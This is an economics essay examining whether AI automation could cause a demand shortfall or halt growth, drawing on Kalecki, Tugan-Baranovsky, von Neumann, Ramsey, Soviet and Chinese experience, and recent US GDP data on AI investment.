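Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports that the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky pointed to Engels' pause, a period in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries when British output per person grew but wages stagnated. This is a good precedent for workers missing out on the gains from new machines, but a poor one for the claim that growth depends on workers' spending. Output kept growing for decades, partly because owners invested so much of their profits.

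*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) estimates how much of the lost demand other people's spending would replace. In the model, the most exposed workers lose 2.5 cents of income for every dollar of extra profit from AI. Spending by owners adds back about 1.6 cents and higher wages elsewhere add 0.5 cents, together offsetting about 86 percent of the loss. Even if AI profits were 10 percent of GDP, the remaining gap would be under 0.04 percent of GDP. The paper presents these figures as a guide to scale, not as an estimate of what has happened. They depend heavily on the small initial loss; if the exposed workers lost 10 cents instead and nothing else changed, the gap would be more than twenty times as large.

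### A local economy with two possible outcomes

Like *The AI Layoff Trap*, *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) assumes that layoffs lead to lost customers. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, automating is a firm's best choice whatever its rivals do. Banerjee and Wang treat this as one possible case. In another, each firm prefers to keep its workers if most other firms do, and to automate if most others automate.

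The model describes a city or region where firms with a full team of people earn more from each dollar of local demand, because people can adapt the service to the customer and take responsibility for it. But a firm has to pay its team even when business is slow, whereas it pays for AI only when it uses it.

For example, suppose a full team costs 100 and automation would remove 75 of that cost. A firm that keeps its full team earns 0.4 more per unit of local demand than it would if it automated. People outside the local firms' workforce spend 150 per firm, and workers spend half their wages locally. If every firm keeps its team, local demand is 150 + 50 = 200 per firm, and the full team earns an extra 80, which is more than the 75 it costs to keep. If every firm automates, workers earn only 25 per firm, local demand falls to 150 + 12.5 = 162.5, and a full team would earn only an extra 65.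 Each firm then does better by automating, even though local demand is low only because the other firms automated.

This example holds wages fixed. In the full model, wages fall as firms automate, which makes it cheaper to rebuild a team but also leaves workers with less to spend. Both outcomes can still occur if the loss of spending power is large enough.

Banerjee and Wang state that no income disappears from the economy. In their model, owners and the AI company spend their income outside the local market. This makes the model more convincing for a town that loses its office jobs than for the whole world, which has no outside market. The model also suggests that if a temporary subsidy kept enough firms from automating, the others might keep their teams even after it ended. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, firms would automate as soon as the subsidy stopped.

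### Prices, interest rates and government payments

The Citrini scenario describes its spiral as having no natural brake, but Economic Forces replies that prices act as one. If AI makes legal advice or software cheaper, customers have money left over for other things. Lower wages also make it worth hiring people for work that used to be too expensive.

Economic Forces supports this with the principle of comparative advantage. Suppose AI is 100 times as good as people at coding but only 10 times as good at caring for patients. Using AI for care then means giving up a lot of valuable coding, so it makes sense to leave the care to people. This is a good reason to expect some work for people as long as AI capacity is scarce. But it doesn't show how well that work will pay, and the spending claim is about how much workers have to spend.

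Falling prices can also do harm when people have debts. A family that earns $5,000 a month and pays $2,000 of it on a mortgage has $3,000 left. If prices and wages both fall by a fifth, the family earns $4,000 but still pays $2,000 on the mortgage. The remaining $2,000 buys what $2,500 used to buy, so the family has to consume a sixth less. The lender is better off by the same amount, but lenders often spend less of an extra dollar than borrowers do. American households owe about $13 trillion on their mortgages, according to Citrini Research.

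Central banks usually respond to weak spending by cutting interest rates. This makes it cheaper for firms to borrow for a new factory and for families to buy a house, and it makes saving less rewarding. The Citrini scenario dismisses rate cuts because they would not change the fact that an AI agent can do a product manager's $180,000 job for $200 a month. But rate cuts can keep total spending up without restoring that job if they lead other people or firms to buy more, which might create jobs elsewhere.

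A central bank cannot push interest rates much below zero, because people can hold cash instead, which pays no interest. If it would take a rate of minus 3 percent to bring spending up to the economy's capacity, a central bank stuck at zero will leave spending too low. Falling prices make this worse because borrowers care about the real interest rate, which is roughly the interest rate minus expected inflation. At an interest rate of zero, the real rate is minus 2 percent if people expect prices to rise by 2 percent a year, but plus 2 percent if they expect prices to fall by that much. A single drop in prices helps people buy more, but if they expect prices to keep falling, they have a reason to wait.

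Governments can still act when interest rates are at zero. When Kalecki's economy includes a government, a budget deficit adds to profits just as investment does. In the earlier example, layoffs cut sales from $100 billion to $80 billion. If the government borrows $20 billion from people who were not going to spend it and gives it to the laid-off workers, who spend all of it, sales return to $100 billion. Profits rise from $40 billion to $60 billion, so owners as a group gain as much in profits as they lent.

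A basic income would work in a similar way if the government borrowed to pay for it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas are right that it would not stop firms in their model from automating too much. But the spending claim is about whether anyone will buy the output, and a basic income could give people the money to buy it without changing the automation rate.

In the scenario, governments struggle to pay because most US federal revenue comes from taxes on people's work. Receipts fall 12 percent below official projections while politicians argue about what to do. In the long run, governments would need to replace the lost revenue by taxing profits or consumption. The loss is a weaker objection during a slump, because a government that borrows in its own currency can spend before it changes its taxes. Such spending normally causes inflation when firms are already producing all they can, but it is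 much less likely to when goods are going unsold and AI is making them cheaper.

Governments have supported household incomes on a large scale before. In April 2020, when US unemployment rose to nearly 15 percent during the pandemic, federal payments raised households' total after-tax income. Political agreement on such payments may be harder to reach over AI, because the job losses could be gradual and have no obvious end.

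### How long a shortfall could last

Flight thinks a lasting fall in demand would happen only if firms adopted AI much faster and replaced nearly all labour, almost none of the profits went into investment, governments did nothing, and computing expanded without limit.

An ordinary slump does not require conditions this strict. The United States had a severe one after 2008 without a great wave of automation. Unemployment reached 10 percent in October 2009 and took six years to fall to 5 percent, and the Federal Reserve kept its main interest rate near zero for most of that time. The government responded, but not by enough to restore full employment quickly. AI could do similar damage without replacing nearly all workers, especially if layoffs set off a financial crisis like the one in the Citrini story.

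A shortfall that never ends is more plausible under Flight's conditions. If interest rates are well above zero when the layoffs begin, the central bank has room to cut them. If owners invest or consume their new profits, or if displaced workers soon find jobs that pay about as well, the shortfall is smaller. In these cases it would probably last for months or a few years.

A shortage of spending could last much longer if interest rates reached zero and governments refused to run large deficits. The shortage would be largest if firms saw nothing worth building and most of the new income went to people who saved it, such as the wealthiest owners, who may already have most of what they want to buy. Debts and the expectation of falling prices would slow the recovery. Even then, the economy would stay depressed only if policy kept failing, because a government could end the shortage by sending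 people money.

The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, traces the disagreement about AI and jobs to uncertainty about how soon AI will do many tasks reliably and how strongly the economy will create new work. It recommends trying out wage insurance, which pays people part of the difference when they have to take a lower-paying job. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, wage insurance would raise η, the share of lost pay that workers recover. If η in the illustrative case rose from 30 to 65 percent, the lost spending per automated task would halve, and so would the gap between the automation rate the firms chose and the common rate that would be best for them.

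### Jobs and spending so far

So far AI appears to have affected particular groups of workers much more than total employment. Flight put US unemployment at 4.28 percent in February 2026 and noted that job advertisements for software engineers were 11 percent higher than a year earlier. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff around the same time, and that its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of those jobs unnecessary. They also report that more than 100,000 technology workers lost their jobs in 2025, with AI cited as a main reason in over half the cases. The real share could be lower, because companies may prefer blaming AI to admitting that they hired too many people.

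Losses on this scale are too small to have much effect on total spending. If 100,000 people had each earned $150,000 and stopped spending altogether, consumption would have fallen by $15 billion, or less than 0.1 percent of what US households spend in a year.

The clearest signs of displacement are among young workers. A Stanford study found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 16 percent in relative terms since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 (Fortune, 2026). In an August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put employment in this group 19 percent below that of their peers.

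SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, warns against attributing the whole decline to AI. The decline began early, when AI models could do very little. Interest rates were rising at the time, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, points out that the researchers found more entry-level jobs where AI assists workers instead of replacing them. Anton Korinek, an economist who expects much more capable AI to make labour optional, thinks past experience is a poor guide to what comes next. Even if AI caused the whole decline, it affected young people in a few occupations, who earn only a small part of national income.

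Household spending has been weak recently, but it has not fallen. In the first quarter of 2026, it contributed much less to US growth than private investment did, according to an estimate reported by Advisor Perspectives. We would expect this pattern if investment were making up for cautious consumers, but their caution may have had nothing to do with AI.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, since most other models predict that cheaper technology will raise profits. They acknowledge that displacement has not yet been large or fast enough to show this. In February 2026, Bank of America Institute analysts quoted by Lichtenberg saw the opposite, with profits rising relative to wages as a share of the economy.

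## Can an economy grow while human consumption stands still?

The growth claim is that an economy can keep growing over the decades only if people consume a little more each year. If the claim is true, an economy could recover from a slump and still stop growing later because consumption had stopped rising. Economists were arguing about this by the 1890s, and one of them imagined an economy in which machines did little except make more machines.

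### Tugan-Baranovsky and his critics

In a study of English commercial crises, published in Russian in 1894 and in German in 1901, the Ukrainian economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky argued that a capitalist economy could sell everything it produced, however little people consumed. He was disputing the view, held by many socialists of the time, that capitalism would produce more than it could sell because workers were too poor to buy what they made. He borrowed his method from Karl Marx, who had divided the economy into two departments, one making means of production such as coal and machinery and the other making consumer goods. Tugan argued that everything would sell as long as the two departments were the right size relative to each other.

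Suppose an economy's yearly output, after subtracting the cost of replacing worn-out machines, is worth 100. Workers earn 40 and spend it all. Owners receive the other 60, spending 20 on themselves and 40 on new machines. The next year output is 110, but the machines have replaced so many workers that wages fall to 30. If owners still consume 20, they have 60 left. Everything sells if they spend all 60 on machines and the machine makers have expanded enough to supply them. Consumption has then fallen from 60 to 50 while output has grown by 10%.

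The American Marxist Paul Sweezy (1970) quotes the most extreme version of Tugan's argument in *The Theory of Capitalist Development*. In it, machines replace every worker except one. If the owners also cut their consumption, more and more iron and coal go into producing iron and coal, until the minerals run out. Tugan admitted that this might sound like nonsense. He didn't expect workers to disappear, but used the example to show that his reasoning held even in this extreme case.

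Sweezy found similar views among American economists. John Bates Clark wrote that capitalists who saved everything above a fixed amount would build "more mills that should make more mills for ever" without causing a glut, though he called the case unreal. In 1936 Frank Knight saw no reason why a society with accurate planning couldn't put its whole productive capacity into new capital goods.

Marxists of every faction rejected Tugan's theory. Karl Kautsky was among the first, in *Theories of Crises*, a review published in German in 1902 and in English only in 2019. "Production is and remains production for human consumption", he wrote in a passage that Sweezy quotes. He reasoned that a society consists of people, not machines, and that only human labour creates value. The first reason is a view about what production is for, and it doesn't establish that goods would go unsold if owners produced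 for some other purpose. The second depends on Marx's theory of value, which most economists today reject.

Kautsky had a better answer to Tugan's evidence. Tugan had noticed that mining and machinery were growing faster than consumer industries in every industrial country, and he concluded that human consumption was becoming less important. In a reply quoted in Rosa Luxemburg's *The Accumulation of Capital*, Kautsky points out that a peasant household once grew its own flax and made its own linen, whereas hundreds of firms now contribute to a single shirt, including the makers of the rails and steam engines that carry the cotton to port. Far more of the work now takes place in firms that sell to other firms, but its final product is still a shirt for somebody to wear. The growth Tugan observed could therefore have been derived from demand for consumer goods, and his evidence doesn't show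 whether machine-making could continue without that demand.

Luxemburg agreed that Tugan's sums worked on paper, but asked for whose sake the owners would keep expanding. The coal industry grows to supply the iron industry, which grows to supply the machine industry, which grows to supply the makers of consumer goods, who feed the growing number of coal, iron and machine workers. Luxemburg called this a "merry-go-round in thin air". She argued that the workers' consumption can't be the aim, because for the owners it is only a consequence of expanding, and that the owners' consumption can't be the aim either, because they invest exactly what they have chosen not to consume.

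Rosa Luxemburg concluded that capitalism could expand only by selling to buyers outside it, such as peasants and less developed countries. Michał Kalecki (1971) corrected this in *Selected Essays*. Outside markets help only to the extent that exports exceed imports, because imports absorb spending just as home-made goods do.

Tugan's argument is also circular, as Sweezy points out. The right proportions between the departments are by definition those at which supply equals demand, so supply must equal demand when the proportions are right. The calculations show that an economy could grow while consumption fell, but not whether owners would keep buying the machines.

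### Von Neumann's model

In *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1945) worked out how fast an economy can grow when it puts everything it can spare back into production. The model, which he had presented at Princeton in 1932, describes an economy close to Tugan's, though it has no connection with the Marxist dispute.

In the model, firms make goods out of other goods. Each process uses up some goods and a year later produces others, and the circle can close, so that coal helps to make steel and steel helps to make coal. For every good j, the economy has to satisfy

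α Σᵢ aᵢⱼxᵢ ≤ Σᵢ bᵢⱼxᵢ

Here xᵢ is the scale at which process i runs, aᵢⱼ is the amount of good j it uses at a scale of one, and bᵢⱼ is the amount it produces. The whole economy multiplies by the growth factor α each year, so an α of 1.2 means growth of 20 percent. The condition requires this year's output of every good to cover next year's larger needs.

A matching condition applies to prices. No process can earn more than the going rate of interest on the cost of its inputs, and a process that earns less stays idle. This resembles Kantorovich's rule for shadow prices, with interest added. Von Neumann proved that a solution always exists, that its growth rate equals the interest rate, and that both rates depend only on the available technology. That growth rate is also the fastest at which the economy can grow while keeping its proportions.

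The result depends on the strong assumptions that doubling all inputs doubles output and that land, minerals and labour are unlimited. The model also assumes that workers get the necessities of life and owners reinvest all other income. It treats workers' food as an input to production, like coal for a furnace. *Introducing Formalism in Economics*, a history of the model, compares these workers to draft animals and notes that the owners consume nothing.

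Treating food as an input matters a good deal for the growth claim. Nobody in this economy needs customers who consume for pleasure, because each year's output becomes the next year's inputs. But if production needs workers, doubling output takes twice as many of them, and they eat twice as much food. Human consumption has to grow as fast as everything else, just as a haulage business with more horses needs more oats. The growth claim is then true, but for a reason unrelated to sales. If machines take over the work, food is no longer an input and this reason disappears.

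Michio Morishima added consumption by owners to von Neumann's model in 1960, as the HET Website's *Von Neumann System with Consumption* describes. Owners in his version spend part of their profits on themselves, so the economy's growth rate is lower than the rate of profit. If they consume half of their profits and reinvest the rest, the economy grows at half the rate of profit.

Economists later found that von Neumann's path, the path of fastest balanced growth, matters even to people with different goals. Keeler's *A Twisted Turnpike* (1970) summarises this finding, known as the turnpike theorem, which says that an economy that accumulates capital efficiently over a long period stays close to that path most of the time. The HET Website's *Optimal Growth* explains that the name comes from a comparison with a turnpike, a fast road that rarely starts where you are or ends where you want to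 go. On a long journey, it is still best to join the turnpike early and leave it near the destination.

### Robots and steel

In a simple hypothetical economy, robots do all the work, including mining the ore and building other robots. Each robot produces 0.5 tonnes of steel a year, and building a new one takes 2 tonnes. Every year 5 percent of the robots wear out. Scott Alexander's essay *Ascended Economy?* describes a similar economy, in which two firms trade steel and mining robots with each other indefinitely.

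People take a share c of the steel for cars, houses and anything else they want. The rest, 0.5(1 − c) tonnes per robot, goes into new robots at 2 tonnes each. After subtracting the robots that wear out, the number of robots grows each year by

g = 0.25(1 − c) − 0.05

| Share of steel that people take | Growth per year | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 3.8 years |
| 40% | 10% | 7.3 years |
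| 80% | 0% | Never |
| 90% | −2.5% | Never (output shrinks) |

Growth falls by 2.5 percentage points for each additional tenth of steel output that people consume. The first row is von Neumann's case. Building a robot takes 2 tonnes of steel, and the robot earns its owner 0.5 tonnes a year. Replacing wear takes 0.1 tonnes, which leaves 0.4 tonnes, a return of 20 percent. The growth rate is also 20 percent. The second row is Morishima's case. People consume 0.2 of the 0.4 tonnes left after wear, so growth is half the return, or 10 percent.

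The table holds people's share of the steel constant, so in the second row their consumption rises by 10 percent a year. The growth claim concerns an economy where consumption stops rising. Suppose the economy starts with 1,000 robots and people take 200 tonnes of steel every year.

| Year | Robots | Steel produced (tonnes) | People's share | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 500 | 40% | 10% |
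| 10 | 3,596 | 1,798 | 11% | 17% |
| 20 | 19,669 | 9,834 | 2% | 19.5% |

Growth speeds up, because a fixed amount of consumption takes a smaller share of a larger output. If people had gone on taking 40 percent, there would be only about 6,700 robots after 20 years. In the national accounts, household consumption would stay flat while investment rose rapidly, and GDP would rise with it.

Consumption can stop growth in this economy only by being too high. If people took 400 tonnes a year from the start, the robots could only replace themselves and output would stay at 500 tonnes. If they took more, the stock of robots would shrink a little faster every year until none were left.

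The turnpike theorem also applies here. Suppose the people who own 100 of these robots want as much steel as possible for houses over the next 30 years. If they start building houses at once and keep the number of robots constant, they get 40 tonnes a year, or 1,200 tonnes in total. If they instead put everything into building more robots for 25 years, they will have about 9,500 of them, and can take roughly 19,000 tonnes over the last five years without letting the number fall. For those 25 years the economy would look as pointless as Luxemburg's merry-go-round, even though its owners were building robots to get more houses later.

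All of this depends on the robots never running short of anything. If ore becomes harder to reach as mining expands, each new robot adds less steel than the last, and growth slows even if people consume very little. Tugan accepted that minerals would eventually limit growth. But this limit comes from supply, and selling more cars to households would only make the economy reach it sooner.

The example also takes for granted that somebody turns every spare tonne of steel into another robot. That is the assumption Luxemburg attacked.

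### The Ramsey model

The usual answer in modern economics is that people invest now in order to consume later. In 1928 the British philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out how much a society should save if it cares about consumption both now and in the future. In a modern version of his model, where the return on capital stays constant, output and consumption both grow at the rate

g = (A − d − r)/s

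In this formula, A is what a unit of capital produces in a year, measured in units of capital. For the robots it is 0.25, since half a tonne of steel makes a quarter of a robot. The share of capital that wears out each year is d, or 0.05. Impatience is r, the rate at which people value consumption less because it comes later. How quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more is s. When people's consumption rises by 1 percent, they value an extra unit 1 percent less if s is 1, and 2 percent less if s is 2.

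The formula comes from comparing a tonne of steel consumed now with a tonne invested. An invested tonne grows by A − d, or 20 percent, in a year. But people will value each tonne less by then, by r because they have to wait for it and by s × g because they will be richer. They should keep shifting consumption into the future until the gain equals the loss, when A − d = r + s × g. Rearranging this gives the formula.

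If people's impatience is 10 percent a year and s is 1, the economy grows by 0.25 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 10 percent a year and people consume 40 percent of the steel, as in the second row of the first robot table. If their impatience is only 2 percent, growth is 18 percent and they consume 8 percent of the steel. The more patient society starts out consuming a fifth as much as the other, but consumes more after about 20 years. If impatience is 20 percent, investing isn't worth the wait and the economy doesn't grow.

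Luxemburg thought that an owner's consumption couldn't explain investment, because investing means not consuming. Ramsey's savers consume some of their steel and invest the rest so that they can consume more in later years. Consumption is therefore the purpose of their saving, even though every tonne they consume slows growth. They don't need customers for the robots, because they want robots as a way to get more steel.

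However, the model supports part of the growth claim. Its output and consumption grow at the same rate, because savers who expected never to consume more would have no reason to build more robots. If s is very high, people have little use for extra consumption once they have a comfortable amount. With impatience of 2 percent and s equal to 18, the formula gives growth of only 1 percent a year. The robots could still multiply by nearly 20 percent a year, but their owners would rather take most of the steel now than get far more later, when they are rich.

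A plan to invest everything forever would make no sense to these savers either, because it would produce as many robots as possible at every date but no one would ever get anything from them. Economists usually exclude such plans by requiring that people don't leave wealth unused forever. The requirement is reasonable for people who save only to consume, but it rules out Tugan's economy by assumption.

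### The golden rule

Even people who save in order to consume can invest too much when returns diminish. This can't happen with the robots described so far, because each new one earns 20 percent a year and the economy never grows faster than that, so giving up steel now always makes more steel available later.

Suppose all the robots work a single ore deposit, and K robots together produce 2√K tonnes of steel a year. Four times as many robots then produce only twice as much steel. Each year 5 percent of the robots wear out, and replacing them takes 0.1 tonnes of steel for every robot in the fleet. People can consume the rest without changing the number of robots.

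| Robots | Steel produced (tonnes) | Steel for replacements | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 225 | 30 | 22.5 | 7.5 |
| 400 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

People can consume the most with 100 robots. One more robot would then add 0.1 tonnes of steel a year, just enough to cover its own wear, and each further robot would add less than it takes to maintain. With 400 robots, the economy produces twice as much as with 100, but all the output goes into maintaining the robots.

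In 1961 the American economist Edmund Phelps called the best level of saving the golden rule of accumulation, because each generation saves what it would have wanted earlier generations to save. In an economy that grows at a steady rate, saving follows this rule when the return on capital, after depreciation, equals the growth rate. If the return is lower, the economy has accumulated too much capital. People could consume part of it now and still consume more in every later year, because they would have less capital to maintain.

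An economy that overaccumulates by moving from 100 robots to 225 has higher GDP for as long as it keeps them, but its people are permanently worse off. That is a strong reason not to treat growth as a goal in itself, but it is not evidence that growth needs consumers. Growth eventually stops here because of the ore deposit, which would keep the number of robots from rising above 400 even if people consumed nothing.

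Ramsey's savers would stop much earlier. If their impatience is 5 percent a year, they stop at 25 robots, when another one would earn only 5 percent after wear. But real economies have no single saver who makes this choice. When each generation saves for its own retirement and capital is the only thing to save in, people may together build up too much or too little of it.

### When lower wages reduce saving

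*Robots Are Us*, a 2015 paper by the economists Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff, Guillermo LaGarda and Jeffrey Sachs, describes how better machines could make an economy poorer in the long run. The mechanism in its model differs from the spending claim, although the paper's summary sounds similar when it refers to smart machines undermining their own customer base.

People in the model live for two periods. When young they work and save part of their wages, and when old they live on what they saved. Firms produce goods with capital and software, which highly skilled programmers write. At first, software quickly becomes useless and programmers have to keep replacing it. Then technology improves and software lasts longer. This makes good software worth more, so programmers' wages rise for a while. But as old software accumulates, firms need less new code. Programmers' wages fall, and many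 of them move into other work, where they compete with the people already doing it.

Young people with lower wages save less, so the next generation has less capital to work with. If the loss of capital outweighs the gain from better software, output falls below where it started. For example, if output is proportional to the square root of the product of capital and software, an economy with 60 percent more software but half as much capital would produce √(1.6 × 0.5), or about 89 percent, of what it did before.

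No goods go unsold during this decline. Older people gain from the new technology at first and spend their gains on consumption. The economy shrinks because it consumes too much of its output and invests too little, the opposite of what happens in a slump.

The remedies therefore also differ. In a slump, it helps to give money to people who will spend all of it. In this model, such a payment would reduce investment further if the government raised the money from people who would have saved it. Benzell and his co-authors found that the right transfers between generations and types of worker could prevent the decline, partly by leaving the young with enough income to save.

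The result depends on the assumption that saving comes from young people's wages. In most rich countries, companies and wealthy households save a great deal out of profits. If owners reinvest much of what they gain when wages fall, capital can grow, as it does in the robot economy, instead of shrinking. The model is a useful warning about societies where owners spend the gains from automation on themselves, but it doesn't support the idea that growth would fail because people consumed too little.

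### Why owners might keep investing

Ramsey's savers build a robot with every tonne of steel they save, so the model leaves out Keynes's point that saving need not lead to investment. Kalecki made a similar criticism of Tugan in a 1967 essay. He agreed that an economy could sell all its output at any level of consumption if investment was large enough. But he wrote that Tugan wrongly assumed "that what may happen is actually happening". Tugan never explained why owners would invest that much year after year.

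Kalecki's example is an economy whose capital grows by 4 percent a year. Another 3 percent wears out, so firms invest 7 percent of the value of their capital every year. They keep this up because their sales are also growing by 4 percent. Then, for some reason, they invest only 6 percent, a seventh less than they would have. Profits fall in proportion, and so do the owners' own consumption and the wages of the people who supplied them. Firms now have more equipment than they can use, and many no longer want to invest even 6 percent. Kalecki saw nothing in this economy that would restore the old growth rate. It might settle at zero growth, with investment just covering wear.

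If the robot economy worked this way, steel would pile up whenever owners lost interest in new robots, and the mills would cut production. If households then bought more, output would rise. Consumption slows growth when the economy is using all its capacity, but it can support growth when owners don't want to invest what they save. Central banks and governments can also make up for a shortage of investment, though Kalecki's example leaves them out.

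Kalecki thought new technology was the main thing that kept investment going. A firm that invests today expects an advantage over rivals with older equipment, so it may have a reason to invest even if the total market isn't growing. He added that this might not produce enough investment to use all of an economy's capacity. He also criticised Luxemburg for writing as if owners decided together whether to invest. A single steelmaker only has to believe that someone will buy its steel, even if owners as a class might see no purpose in endless expansion.

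Some critics thought it absurd for an economy to make machines for their own sake. Tugan replied that capitalist firms produce for profit, so they have as much reason to make coal and steel as bread if both are profitable. Kalecki considered this argument Tugan's lasting contribution. Sweezy noticed that it put Tugan's Marxist critics in an awkward position, because Marx himself had insisted that capitalist firms aim to increase the value they own, not to satisfy people's needs. Sweezy answered that capitalism does contain a contradiction between the purpose of production and the purpose of firms.

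Profit can explain why each firm in a loop keeps producing, but it doesn't fully explain why the loop as a whole keeps running. A steelmaker profits because a robot maker buys its steel, and the robot maker profits because mines buy its robots. Their expectations that the others will keep buying can be self-fulfilling, so the loop could stop if enough firms began to doubt it. A single owner of the whole loop would avoid this problem, but would need some reason to want more robots.

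Some people want wealth for reasons other than consumption. A rich owner may value the power or status that comes with a larger company, and may keep reinvesting long after running out of things to buy. Governments may want a larger industrial base for their armies. Kalecki thought arms orders already played a leading role in American capitalism by the 1960s, and he found an economy that relied on making weapons even more absurd than Tugan's machines. Such owners or governments could keep the robots multiplying while household consumption stayed at 200 tonnes a year. If owners saved only for their own future consumption, growth would last only as long as they expected to want to consume more.

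## Can investment carry growth when households hold back?

From 1928 the Soviet Union tried something close to what Tugan had described. Stalin's government wanted an industrial base for its armies, and its planners decided what to build, so they could order another steelworks without waiting for households to buy more.

### The Soviet Union

The planners could work from a theory that the Soviet economist Grigory Feldman published in 1928. He divided the economy into Marx's two departments and showed that it would eventually grow faster if more of its new machines went into making machines. Households would consume less for some years but more later.

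The American economist Abram Bergson, who later reconstructed the Soviet national accounts, estimated that household consumption fell from about four fifths of output in 1928 to a little over half in 1937, while investment rose from roughly a tenth to roughly a quarter. Output grew by about 5 or 6 percent a year between 1928 and 1940, according to Western estimates. The state seized grain from the countryside to feed the cities and pay for imported machinery, and millions of people died in the famine of 1932 and 1933.

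Economists disagree about what happened to the survivors' living standards. Bergson found that consumption per person hardly changed between 1928 and 1937. Robert Allen recalculated it in *Farm to Factory* (2003) and found a rise of roughly a fifth. If Bergson was right, output grew quickly for about a decade with almost no rise in consumption per person. That would be good evidence that growth can continue for years without such a rise, but a decade is too short to show whether it can continue indefinitely.

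In the Soviet Union, investment's share of output roughly doubled between 1950 and the 1980s, to around 30 percent, but growth slowed from nearly 6 percent a year in the 1950s to about 2 percent in the early 1980s. A lack of buyers is unlikely to explain the slowdown, because the state bought what its factories made, and shoppers queued for goods with money they had no other way to spend.

William Easterly and Stanley Fischer proposed a different explanation in *The Soviet Economic Decline* (1995). The stock of machines and buildings grew much faster than the workforce, and machines were a poor replacement for workers. Easterly and Fischer estimated the elasticity of substitution between Soviet capital and labour at about 0.4. A value below one means the two are hard to replace with each other.

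A simple formula with an elasticity of 0.5 shows what this does to growth:

Y = 2/(1/K + 1/L)

Here Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. With one unit of each input, output is 1. If labour stays at 1 and capital doubles to 2, output rises by a third, to 1.33. The second doubling of capital adds 20 percent, and the third adds only 11 percent. Output never reaches 2, however much capital the country builds.

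Low consumption may also have held the Soviet economy back by giving people little reason to work hard, since a bonus is worth less when the shops are empty. This effect is hard to separate from other Soviet problems, such as heavy military spending and managers who had little to gain from new technology. But if it was important, Soviet growth depended partly on consumption because people did the work, even though the state never needed them as customers.

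### China

China's economy relies much more on markets, but its households also receive a small share of what it produces. Consumption is 41 percent of GDP, according to Asia Society's *The Stakes*, compared with about 68 percent in the United States. Investment is about 40 percent of GDP, compared with roughly a quarter worldwide. Output grew by an average of nearly 10 percent a year in the three decades after 1980.

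Consumption can grow fast even when it is a low and falling share of GDP. Between 2000 and 2010, China's household consumption fell from about 46 to about 35 percent of GDP, but GDP became about 2.7 times as large, so household consumption roughly doubled. China's record therefore shows that consumption can grow much more slowly than output for a decade, but not that output can keep growing when consumption doesn't grow at all.

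China now gets less growth from its investment. Around 2010 it invested about 47 percent of GDP and grew by about 10 percent a year, so each point of growth took 4.7 points of investment. In 2025 it invested about 40 percent and grew by 5 percent, so each point of growth took 8. Regfollower's summary of a review by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) lists decreasing returns to investment, a shrinking workforce and slower productivity growth among the reasons to expect slower growth.

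Michael Pettis, an American economist who teaches in Beijing, has long argued that China has built more than it can use productively, and that growth will keep slowing unless households receive a larger share of income. The Chinese economist Justin Yifu Lin disagrees, arguing that China still has less capital per worker than rich countries, and that investment in better technology and infrastructure is what raises productivity and, later, household incomes.

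Falling returns alone can't settle this dispute, because an economy can have too many factories and still sell everything they make. A shortage of buyers should also push down prices. Chinese consumer prices did not rise on average in 2025, and the average price of everything the country produced fell, according to IANS's *IMF urges China to shift growth model, warns of downside risks*. The IMF (2026) described private demand within China as lacklustre. Newswav's *IMF urges China to pivot towards consumer-led expansion* (2026) reports that nearly a third of the year's growth came from net exports, so foreign buyers made up for some of the weakness at home. Countries can't all do this at once, because a trade surplus in one requires a deficit in others.

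This is good evidence that demand is currently limiting Chinese output. More household spending would help, but so would more spending by the government or by firms with something useful to build. What firms have already built is also part of the problem. The *Annual Consultation Report China 2025* (2026) from AMRO, which monitors East Asian economies, attributes excessive investment in a few sectors to official incentives. A country can still need more investment in some areas, such as hospitals, when it has overinvested in others, such as solar panels.

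Chinese households save a lot partly because they can't count on the state if they become ill or lose their jobs. The IMF's *How China's Economy Can Pivot to Consumption-led Growth* (2026) cites evidence that doubling social spending in rural areas could raise consumption by as much as 2.4 percent of GDP over five years. Giving 200 million rural migrants the same status as other city residents could add another 0.6 percent. These reforms could bring idle factories back into use, but they would do little about the shrinking workforce.

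### What AI has added to American growth

Some commentators think investment in AI is now driving growth in the United States as investment in factories and railways did in China. The boom is large, but much of the equipment is imported, and GDP measures only what a country produces itself.

Suppose a company builds a data centre in Texas for $100 million, including $60 million for servers made in Mexico. Investment rises by $100 million and net exports fall by $60 million, so American GDP rises by $40 million. Subtracting the imports only cancels out the servers already counted in investment, so the imports themselves do not reduce GDP.

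The subtraction makes a large difference. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) estimates the difference for 2025 using investment in computers, related equipment and software. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by Federal Reserve economists, also includes data centres and power facilities. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports the note's figures for the two most recent quarters it covered.

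| Estimate | Quarter | Added to annualised growth before imports | After imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First, 2025 | Over 1 point | About 0.3 points |
| Soto and colleagues | Fourth, 2025 | 0.75 points | 0.14 points |
| Soto and colleagues | First, 2026 | About 1.18 points | 0.73 points |

The U.S. economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, nearly twice as fast as in the second, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) calculates that imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from growth that quarter as investment in computers and software added. On this measure, AI's direct contribution to growth was therefore close to zero in the fastest quarter for three years.

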